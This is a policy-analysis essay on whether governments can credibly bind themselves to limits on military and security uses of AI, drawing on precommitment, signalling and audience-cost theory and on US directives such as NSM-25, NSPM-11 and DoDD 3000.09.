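# Can states credibly commit to limits on their own use of advanced AI?

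## What it means for a state to bind itself

A limit on AI authority is a rule by which a state restricts what its own agencies may let AI systems decide or do. Governments have announced such limits for the launch of nuclear weapons, for military force more generally and for some kinds of police surveillance. Unlike ordinary regulation of AI companies, these limits apply to the state that makes them, and this causes most of the difficulty.

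The best-known example dates from 16 November 2024, when President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. They agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs included the same clause in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement together before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The United States was repeating an earlier commitment that China had now joined. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls China's joining a valuable first step with much work still to do.

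That clause is the whole promise. It does not define human control, so it is unclear whether it covers only the final order or also the warning systems and target lists that shape the order. It provides for no inspections or penalties. The American readout is far more concrete about drugs: China had by then put 55 dangerous synthetic drugs and precursor chemicals under legal control, shut online platforms that supplied the chemicals and made arrests. Outsiders can check at least some of that, but they cannot see whether a person or a machine is making the decisions in an American or Chinese command post.

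Both governments probably meant the commitment they made in Lima, but their sincerity is weak evidence about what a different president would do, or what the same president would do a few minutes into a missile alert.

### Ulysses and the mast

The standard example of someone who distrusts a later self is Homer's Ulysses. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster built a theory on this story. Such acts are usually called precommitment, which means acting today to remove an option from one's later self or make it less attractive.

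Elster's own definition, as the philosopher Verbeek (2007) restates it, is that an agent commits herself if acting now removes some of her later options and adds none. If Ulysses does nothing now, he can later sail past the rocks or steer for them. If he binds himself, he can only sail past. People normally don't want to give up options, as Elster concedes in *Ulysses Revisited*, where he contrasts self-binding with the ordinary case in which people prefer more money to less and more occupations to fewer.

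Elster argues that Ulysses could not rely on a resolution to sail past the Sirens and had to be tied to the mast. Verbeek traces this argument to a view about preference, on which an agent prefers x to y if and only if she chooses x when she can have either. On that view nobody can choose against a preference, so once the song has changed what Ulysses wants, his earlier resolution is useless and only the rope will hold him. Other philosophers, including Edward McClennen, think a rational person can adopt a plan and stick to it. The dispute matters less for states than for individuals, because the people who rely on a state's promise cannot see its resolve but can sometimes see the external constraints on it.

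In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party to a bargain can gain by giving up freedom of action, provided the other side knows it has done so. One of his examples is a company's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody can sue will struggle to borrow, because lenders have little reason to trust its promise to repay.

A promise can also fail without any weakness of will or change in goals. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper mostly about economic policy, illustrates this with a short example about floods. A government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never put up dams there. If people believe the announcement, they stay away and the policy costs nothing. But if they build anyway, the government's best option is to put up dams to protect the houses. Everyone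 can work this out in advance, so they build, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted.

Economists call it time inconsistency when the policy that is best to announce now is no longer the best one to carry out later. A commitment is credible when others expect the promiser to keep it because keeping it will still be the better choice when the time comes.

A government can easily come to have reason to break its own limits on AI, just as one that has promised not to protect houses built on a flood plain has reason to protect them once people live there. It may sincerely prefer a world in which no army lets software choose targets, and say so. But if a war starts and the enemy's drones arrive faster than human operators can respond, letting software choose targets then looks like the better choice.

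### Why a state is not Ulysses

Unlike Ulysses tied to the mast, a government can usually undo its own bonds. A legislature can repeal a law it passed, and a minister who signed an order can sign another. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that a ruler with obligations only to himself has none, because whoever can bind can also release. *Holmes*, part of the notes on constitutional theory at adambrown.info, likewise points out that there is nobody to enforce a promise to oneself.

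Rulers also change. Ulysses was bound by his own order, but a president can inherit a promise that a predecessor made. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) pointed out that Biden was preparing to leave office when he and Xi reached the Lima agreement. Xi was accepting a promise from an administration with about nine weeks left.

It is not obvious that an earlier ruler's decision should prevail over a later one's. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) asks why a constitutional framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people's lives today. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the international relations scholar Krzysztof Pelc (2026) describes asking his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The Ulysses who ordered the ropes had foresight, but the one tied to the mast has heard the Sirens'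 song. A later government may likewise know things about AI that the earlier one did not.

Holmes replies that an inherited constitution can protect democratic deliberation as well as restrict it. Something similar is true of a rule that reserves nuclear launch decisions for humans. It stops a future president from handing the decision to a machine but leaves the other options open. Handing it over would itself be a much more drastic precommitment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Schelling's logic suggests that this is partly because an enemy who expects a machine to fire back cannot hope that the president will decide not to. If that is right, a nuclear state has a standing motive to want the automated launch decisions that the Lima statement rules out.

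No court can force the great powers to keep their word. In November 2026 the United States, China and Russia issued a joint "peace declaration" in Shenzhen, reaffirming that nuclear war must never be fought and pledging to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. Vladimir Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

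Elster later came to doubt that self-binding describes politics well. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits this change to a criticism from the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He notes that Ulysses bound himself but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

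The chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, citing the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, on the Persian kings, who could not repeal a law once it was made. In that chapter of Daniel, the king's officials persuade him to ban prayer to anyone but himself. He regrets the decree almost at once but still has to send Daniel to the lions. The law bound the king, but his officials had designed it to trap Daniel.

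Seip's remark fits much of what governments say about AI. In March 2026 a spokesman for China's defence ministry said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. According to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), he was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. China could use the principle to rebuke a rival without giving anything up. Yet both China and the United States declined to join the declaration at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported.

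Such limits can still be worthwhile. A state that wants to constrain its rival may have to accept the same limits itself, which is one plausible reading of Lima.

### Three kinds of limit

Some limits reserve a particular decision for humans, however well a machine might make it. The Lima statement sets such a limit, and France and the United Kingdom have issued similar statements, as a commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) noted.

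Other commitments require human judgment over force in general. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The public knows of the agreement mainly from Bessent's television interview, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described its scope inconsistently, once as "any military decisions" that AI makes and once as only the launch of a "major military operation". Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

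A state can also forbid a use altogether. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bars police from using live facial recognition and other real-time biometric identification in public places, except in listed cases such as the search for a missing person or an imminent terrorist threat. Outside those cases, a ban like this is easier to apply than a requirement for human involvement, because a camera network either matches faces in real time or does not. Human involvement is a matter of degree, and even an officer who approves a hundred machine-chosen targets in an hour is involved in every one of them.

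### From speech to hardware

How hard a limit is to undo depends a great deal on the form a state gives it. A speech is the easiest to undo, because the state can reverse it in a later speech or just stop mentioning it. An executive directive, which is an order from a president or minister to the agencies below, is the next easiest. The US Defense Department has one on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. A directive gives officers a rule to obey and cite, but whoever holds the office that issued it can rewrite it.

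Repealing a statute requires a legislative vote, which takes time and draws publicity. Changing a constitution usually takes more than an ordinary majority. A treaty involves other governments, which can respond to a breach by breaking the treaty themselves. Physical or technical restraints bind a state most tightly. If a missile has no electronic connection through which software could fire it, software cannot fire it until engineers build one, whatever leaders have said.

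The order is only rough, because many treaties allow a party to leave after giving notice, and some expire. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts. The institute, part of the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can rebuild the old treaty-based approach in a world of three nuclear "peers". It sees possible room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap, perhaps more than elsewhere in either field. But for now, most of the limits that nuclear powers accept on military AI are likely to come from the weak end of the scale.

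### Crisis, change of leadership, competition

Some limits only describe what a state would have done anyway. Three tests help to identify the ones that bind. The first is whether officials still obey the rule in a crisis, when obeying it looks dangerous. The second is whether the rule constrains new leaders who never agreed to it. The third is whether the state still follows the rule when it believes a rival is gaining by ignoring it.

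The idea behind the Lima statement has outlasted the president who first agreed to it with Xi, but it has not become more detailed. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the two did not discuss it in depth. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found in May that no further talks had followed, and urged Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons. Six months later, the two sides reached the understanding that Bessent described, which is broader than the Lima clause but no more precise. The Breaking Defense commentary had proposed in 2025 that the two leaders direct their governments to work on implementation and verification. A year later, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) was still calling for agreements to turn a broad political principle into operational safeguards.

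No crisis has publicly tested the promise, and the United States, at least, has had little temptation to break it. Scharre and Depp report that, for now, the Department of Defense gives AI in nuclear operations a lower priority than AI in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. A clean record under these conditions is weak evidence that a state would keep the promise when it strongly wanted to break it.

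Bessent claimed that the race for AI supremacy would not affect the Shenzhen understanding, because keeping a human involved in major operations has "nothing to do with competition". That is true only as long as human involvement does not reduce speed or accuracy. If either government came to believe that the other's machines made equally good decisions faster, it would start to see its own human decision-makers as a handicap.

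## What it costs to break a promise

A government that starts to see its human decision-makers as a handicap has in effect put a value on removing them. That value is the gain from breach (G), meaning what a state expects to win by breaking its limit at a given moment. Against it stands the expected cost of breach, which is the chance that others see the breach and punish it (p) times the size of the punishment (C). If nothing but self-interest keeps the state to its word, the limit holds only while

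G < p × C.

Suppose a government values the military advantage of breaking a limit at 100 and the diplomatic damage of being caught at 400, on the same scale. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the expected damage is 80 and the government gains by breaking the limit. If the chance is 0.3, the expected damage is 120 and it does better to comply. The break-even point is 0.25, so slightly better monitoring can make a promise credible when it wasn't before.

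Suppose better AI makes the gain ten times larger, so G is 1,000. A state that is certain to be caught still loses only 400, so no chance of detection is high enough to deter it. Only a heavier punishment could, and with a 0.3 chance of detection, C would have to exceed 3,333.

No defence ministry has a figure for G, and officials also obey rules out of habit, conviction or fear of prosecution. The condition is still useful because it shows how a limit that has held for years can fail without any change in the rule or the people in charge. War can raise the gain from letting software choose targets (G). It can also lower the cost of breaking the limit (C) at the same time, because a government that fears defeat this month will not worry much about its reputation next year.

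### Paying now and paying later

Most of the theory about how states can make it harder to go back on their word comes from the study of threats. After 1945 the United States had to convince others that it would go to war for distant interests. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits Schelling with the idea that states could solve this problem by tying their own hands.

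*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can get others to believe them. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty they will suffer only if they don't follow through, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they pay up front, for example by mobilizing troops.

Only tying hands changes the condition for keeping the limit, because it raises C, the cost of breaking it. If a state spends a sum S to prove its good faith, the money is gone whether it later keeps the limit or breaks it, so S drops out of the comparison. Spending S can still be evidence that the state is sincere, if an insincere state would not spend as much.

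In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon adds that the model's reasoning against bluffing does not seem to operate in every real crisis, and he calls this a puzzle.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two categories differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does later. Combining these differences gives four possibilities, including two missing from Fearon's categories, which Quek named installment costs and reducible costs.

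| Cost | When the state pays | Does the bill depend on its later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment | Later | No | Running a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge |
| Reducible | Now | Yes: it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Bomb shelters for civilians |

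A government that threatens war and builds shelters spends money at once, but the shelters would reduce its losses if it fought, which makes the threat easier to believe. To make a promise of restraint credible in the same way, a state would have to make a payment that it gets back by refraining. Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Building a nuclear base abroad, for instance, is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost.

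Quek then tested all four on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The cost attached to the threat was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Cost attached to the threat | None | Low | High |
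|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four mechanisms, a low cost was no more credible than no cost. Average scores dipped slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Quek relates this to Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal may expose a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels. For installment costs, even the high level did not differ significantly from no cost.

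All four versions in the "none" column describe a threat that costs nothing, yet their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. Wording alone moved the answers by more than a high sunk cost did, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The participants were also judging threats by imaginary countries. If promises work the same way, a government that backs a limit on its own AI with a small gesture, such as a modest budget for human oversight, should not expect to impress its rivals.

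### When the gain is enormous

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what happens to these devices when G is very large. They consider the possibility that the United States will acquire very powerful AI well before anyone else. Some writers think this would give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every domain indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed in it might start a war to prevent it. They therefore look for ways the United States could credibly promise not to use its AI to threaten other countries' survival, a strategy they call restraint.

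This promise is much larger than a promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear launch, but it has the same structure. Its size makes the weak points easier to see.

Patell and Guest describe a power-shift problem, in which a promise made today has to restrain a future state that may be far stronger. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a fine that looks ruinous now may look trivial later. Other governments normally punish a promise-breaker in their later dealings with it, but a dominant state may no longer need those dealings. So the gain from breaking the promise (G) rises while the punishment (C) falls. If the gain grows to 1,000 while dominance cuts the punishment from 400 to 200, a state that is certain to get caught still gains 800 overall.

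The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. In signaling theory, a state's "type" is its hidden character, here meaning how much it would want to exploit an overwhelming advantage. The standard models treat type as fixed, but governments get new leaders, and leaders change their aims. Rivals may also suspect that the prospect of dominance will itself make a moderate government aggressive, since no official has ever held that much power.

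The appendices set this out as a short game. State A privately knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and sends a signal of size m. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If B holds back, A gets its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploitation is worth V_D to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and B loses V_B. Because V_B is greater than c, B would rather fight now than be exploited later. If A doesn't use its advantage, both sides get zero.

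When A ties its hands, it incurs a penalty m only if it exploits. An aggressive A will then refrain if V_D ≤ m. This is the condition for keeping a limit when detection is certain, with V_D in place of G and m in place of C. If V_D is 100, a penalty of 100 is just enough.

B learns nothing about A's character from the promise. An aggressive A would make the same promise, because promising prevents the war and has no downside until later. When the promise works, it does so by making exploitation unattractive even to an aggressive state, so B can rely on it without trusting A. Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive state will refuse to promise if the penalty exceeds V_D by at least c and the state thinks leaving its advantage unused is more dangerous than war now, perhaps because B might catch up. A willingness to promise reveals good intentions only in that case.

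Sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one in this game, because the aggressive state will accept any cost that the restrained state will, and then break its word. Let c be 50 and V_D be 100. A restrained A will accept a sunk cost of up to 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive A will accept up to 150, because it avoids the same war and also keeps its chance to exploit. In a territorial dispute, the state that really means to fight will usually accept a higher cost to show it, because it values the territory more. Installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs. Reducible costs work like tied hands, because the state recovers them only by keeping its promise.

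This result assumes that restraint is worth no more to a sincere state than to an insincere one. Many limits on military AI don't fit that assumption. A government that worries its software will misread a radar screen has a reason to keep humans in charge even if no rival is watching. It might pay for training and extra crews that a government without that worry would consider a waste, and such spending would then be evidence of its intentions.

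To model type shift, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained A turns aggressive with some probability before it gets its advantage. B then holds back only if that probability is at most c/V_B. If B would lose 50 from war (c) and 500 from exploitation (V_B), it will tolerate a probability of up to 10%. The formula assumes that an aggressive A will exploit its advantage. If the penalty is large enough to stop even an aggressive government, the shift does no harm. The danger comes from penalties that would deter today's moderate leaders but not an ambitious successor.

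B needs less reassurance if it is unsure what AI can do. Using the same figures, if B is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it needs to believe that the chance of exploitation is at most 0.1. But if B sees a 0.5 chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 0.5 chance that the United States would gain it if it is, B can tolerate a 0.4 chance that the United States would exploit it, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty the realistic case, and argue that modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. If a rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise also needs to last only until then.

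Their argument is sound but limited, because uncertainty only lowers the amount of reassurance that B needs. It does not make the United States more likely to keep its word if the advantage does arrive. The uncertainty may also disappear, since each demonstration that AI confers a military advantage removes some of it, and B may then no longer be satisfied with a promise it once accepted.

Patell and Guest conclude that public promises alone are probably too weak to restrain a state with a decisive advantage, and they go on to discuss more speculative technical devices. Most limits on AI authority have far less at stake, and for those, the penalty for breaking a public promise could be enough to make a leader keep it, if anyone would actually impose that penalty.

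### Would anyone make the leader pay?

Political scientists call the penalty for breaking a promise an audience cost. Voters, powerful figures at home or other governments may impose it. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used experiments in public opinion surveys to provide the first direct evidence that voters would do so. People disapproved of hypothetical leaders who threatened another country and then backed down. The effect appeared under a wide range of conditions, grew with the level of escalation, and was especially clear among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. Preliminary evidence suggested that people cared about the reputation of their country or its leader.

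Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for cases since 1945 in which the public punished leaders for backing down in a crisis, and found hardly any. They concentrated on crises where such punishment should have been likely, including Suez, the Iran hostage crisis and the Cuban missile crisis. They found that leaders seldom make the clear commitments that would expose them to punishment, and prefer to warn of unspecified consequences, which leaves them room to retreat. Voters care much more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that wanted peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

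Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who fear punishment avoid threats they might have to abandon. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, and that historians can see what happens to those leaders. They also suspect that surveys exaggerate the effect, since a survey draws the respondent's attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage may not.

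Their point about vagueness applies to states' promises about AI. Voters can hold a leader to a promise only if they can tell when the leader has broken it. The promises made in Lima and Shenzhen are so loose that a government accused of a breach could answer that an officer had approved the strike, that the system only gave advice, or that circumstances had changed. Snyder and Borghard cite a survey experiment in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made backing down prudent. AI is changing so quickly that a leader could often find such information.

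Tomz, Snyder and Borghard all studied threats. A limit on AI authority is a promise to hold back, and there is less evidence about such promises. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested promises to stay out of a conflict and found that Americans disapproved more of a president who broke one. A later replication attempt did not find this effect. *Audience Cost for Conflict Escalation after Pledging Restraint* (2025), which outlines a survey experiment in China, describes promises of restraint as an often overlooked part of the subject.

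Foreign audiences may matter more. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment from May 2024 in which 1,515 American adults read about a future military buildup by either China or Japan. Half also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Everyone then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments. Because both groups read about the same buildup, any difference in their ratings came from the news of the broken promise.

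For China, that news lowered the average rating by 0.40 points and the share who found future commitments believable by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the rating fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Americans seem to forgive an ally more readily than a rival. The news had a weaker effect on other measures, such as willingness to work with the government, and on these it did not hurt China more than Japan. Respondents who no longer believed a country still wanted to cooperate with it on matters of mutual concern.

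When a state breaks a promise, the main consequence is that others are less likely to believe its next one. A state that expects to need many agreements should take this seriously, but it is a weak deterrent for a state that thinks the next few months will decide a war. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a state's allies would be the most lenient, even though their opinion probably matters most to it.

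A penalty for breaking a promise deters a leader only if the leader expects it, and reassures a rival only if the rival knows about it. Snyder and Borghard doubted that authoritarian governments understand how audience costs work in democracies. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,404 Americans who played the public of a threatened country. They correctly perceived that the opposing leader would be penalized at home for backing down. This weakens the doubt but doesn't remove it, because the experiment asked ordinary Americans about threats, whereas officials in Beijing or Moscow would have to make that judgment in a crisis. The use of ordinary citizens matters somewhat less, since Quek notes an earlier study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the general public did.

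### Voters and military AI

Experiments on military AI have mostly measured whether people support particular weapons. There is little direct evidence on whether they would punish a leader who broke a promise about such weapons. People generally favour limits. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, 75% of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, and 76% were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance (Rocco, in *New Poll*).

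If Snyder and Borghard are right that voters care more about the policy itself than about consistency, voters would help enforce limits on AI. Most voters dislike the idea of handing lethal decisions to software, so a leader who did it would lose support with or without an earlier promise. The promise would add a little to that loss by giving critics something to quote.

But a general attitude may not hold in a particular case. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national study, reports that surveys often find the public opposed to these weapons, while experiments in the United States suggest that support depends on the context. Many of those experiments used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval. This is a flaw for measuring general opinion of the weapons, but it is quite realistic for predicting what happens when a government breaks its word,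 because a government that wanted to break a limit would probably start with a target that few voters would defend.

### Giving a rival something to hold

Some critics think a state should not want to make C large enough to bind it. A state that accepts a binding limit gives up an option, and may reveal to a rival which option it lacks. An enemy who knows that a person must approve every launch also knows roughly how long approval takes, and can plan a faster attack.

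Patell and Guest consider a version of this objection, that reassuring adversaries is an undue concession. They reply that the United States would be acting for its own benefit, since it would suffer heavy losses in a war with a power of similar strength even if it won. They point out that at times during the Cold War it deliberately built its nuclear forces for stability instead of the ability to win a nuclear war. This is a good reply where a promise makes war less likely. It is weaker where a rival has little reason to value the promise, because the state then gives something up and gets little or nothing in return.

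Patell and Guest also concede that once a state can make binding promises about its AI, adversaries can press it to make more of them. A government that cannot bind itself has an excuse to refuse, because nobody would believe its guarantee. In Schelling's example, the right to be sued helps a company make credible promises but also exposes it to lawsuits. Patell and Guest leave it to future research to find commitment devices that serve reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, without making unreasonable ones easier to enforce.

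The leaders Snyder and Borghard studied had another reason to stay vague. In a crisis each side is still learning what the other wants, so a leader who commits too early may end up in an unnecessary war. A state that commits firmly to a rule on AI in 2026 could make a similar mistake, because nobody yet knows which uses will turn out to be dangerous. It might forbid a defensive system that would have saved lives and allow a more harmful one.

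Even announcing a limit can backfire. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons to signal restraint, rivals might conclude that it had discovered a new capability and speed up their own programmes.

The most awkward problem is false accusation. So far, the state has been punished only for breaking its promise. But a state that keeps its limit might still face a 0.1 chance of punishment, because a sensor fails or a rival fabricates evidence. With the original numbers, a gain of 100, a penalty of 400 and a 0.3 chance of punishment for a real breach, the honest state expects to lose 40. Breaking the limit raises its expected punishment by only 80, which is less than the gain, so the state no longer has an incentive to keep the limit. Heavier penalties restore that incentive, but they also make errors more harmful. With a penalty of 4,000, even a 2%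 chance of wrongful punishment gives a state that has kept its promise an expected loss of 80. Larger penalties also give rivals more to gain from faking a breach.

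## Who can undo a limit when the government changes

A government can avoid the penalty for breaking a limit by repealing it first. A new leader has little to lose politically from repeal, because they never made the promise and may have won office by attacking the people who did. How long the limit lasts then depends on who can block the repeal. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for each person or body that must agree to a change.

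### Counting the vetoes

The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that a policy becomes harder to change as more players can block the change and as their preferences move further apart. Suppose possible rules on military AI run from 0 (no limit) to 100 (the strictest limit), and the present rule is at 60. The president wants 20, the House of Representatives wants 40, and the senators with the deciding votes want 70. Each accepts a change only if it brings the rule closer to what they want.

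If the rule is a directive, the president moves it to 20. If it is a statute, it stays at 60, because the senators prefer 60 to any lower number, even though the president and the House would welcome one. In this model, a statute is safe as long as it lies between the lowest and highest points the veto players want.

Suppose an election changes the Senate, and the deciding senators now want 50. They prefer anything between 40 and 60 to the present rule of 60, and so do the president and the House. The three can agree to weaken the rule to just above 40. Their separate vetoes make the change smaller but don't prevent it. If all three wanted 20, three vetoes would protect the rule no better than one.

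In the United States the count runs roughly as follows.

| Form of the limit | Who must agree to repeal it |
|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense, or a president who gives them the order |
| Executive order or presidential memorandum | The president |
| Statute | The House, the Senate (where ending debate usually takes 60 of 100 votes) and the president, or two-thirds of both houses without the president |
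| Constitutional rule | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states |

Anglo-American lawyers have long held, following the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, that one ordinary legislature cannot bind the next, so a later legislature can repeal a limit set by statute. Constitutions are the main exception, and a few contain limits on the state's own military power. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and has not been amended since it took effect in 1947. An amendment would need two-thirds of each house of parliament and then a majority of voters in a referendum.

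The veto also makes a cancelled limit hard to restore. A president can cancel a directive in an afternoon, but Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to put it into law over that president's objection.

### What one signature removed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 dealt mainly with AI companies and civilian agencies. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

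The order had called for a separate memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden issued on 24 October 2024 as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), usually known as NSM-25. It called for wider use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies, with safeguards for civil liberties. The memorandum stayed in effect for more than 16 months after the order was revoked, because revoking an executive order does not automatically cancel what officials have done under it.

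The actual prohibitions stood in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It barred national security agencies from using AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as ethnicity, sex, religion or disability;
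- infer a person's emotional state, unless there was a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting government staff;
- infer a person's religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers of that fact;
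- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). One sentence in it rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and so revokes the whole list.

The new memorandum has a shorter list of prohibitions. National security agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Their use of AI must respect the Constitution and privacy law, and commanders and agency heads are accountable for this. Trump also gave officials 90 days to write a classified annex and a new policy on governing AI in national security systems.

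The two lists overlap less than they seem to. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds no new limit, because the law already forbids it. Two of Biden's nine items had the same weakness, because they barred only "unlawful" suppression and discrimination. The others mattered more. For example, no general American statute stops an intelligence agency from using software to infer emotions, but the framework prohibited it. The published text of NSPM-11 contains no counterpart to the rules on emotions, biometric inference, casualty estimates, immigration decisions or nuclear weapons.

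EPIC, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little idea of how to protect them. The White House wrote in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. Neither side had a forum for settling the dispute. NSPM-11 ends with a standard clause under which it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

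The nuclear item is the most instructive loss. Biden put it into the framework 23 days before he and Xi made their statement in Lima. That statement now has a broader successor, the Shenzhen understanding, but the published domestic rule that required American agencies to act on the statement is gone. The classified annex may well contain a replacement, but officials in Beijing cannot read it, so it cannot reassure them.

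### A directive that survived for thirteen years

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It lasted longer than one would expect from counting veto players, since any later deputy secretary could have cancelled it.

Neither the first Trump administration nor the Biden administration undid the Pentagon's limits on autonomous weapons, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Under Trump, the Pentagon amended the directive once, in May 2017, to correct organizational titles and references. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, a Biden appointee, then approved a full replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept the substance of the old version. The department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy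 in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), attributed the revision to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, and described the core as unchanged. CNAS (2023) pointed out that the central requirement, that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", stayed word for word the same.

The directive probably lasted because it restricted the Pentagon very little. It set up reviews and testing for autonomous weapons without banning them, and commanders want weapons that work anyway. It also applied to only one department. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it did not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and urged the United States to adopt national law as well as policy. The gain from breach (G) in the earlier condition for keeping a limit was small, so it hardly mattered how many people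 could repeal the rule.

By 2026 the gain looked larger. The United States had used AI to help select targets on a large scale in Iran, and the administration wanted faster adoption across the armed forces. In NSPM-11 Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The new version was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions instead of rewriting it wholesale.

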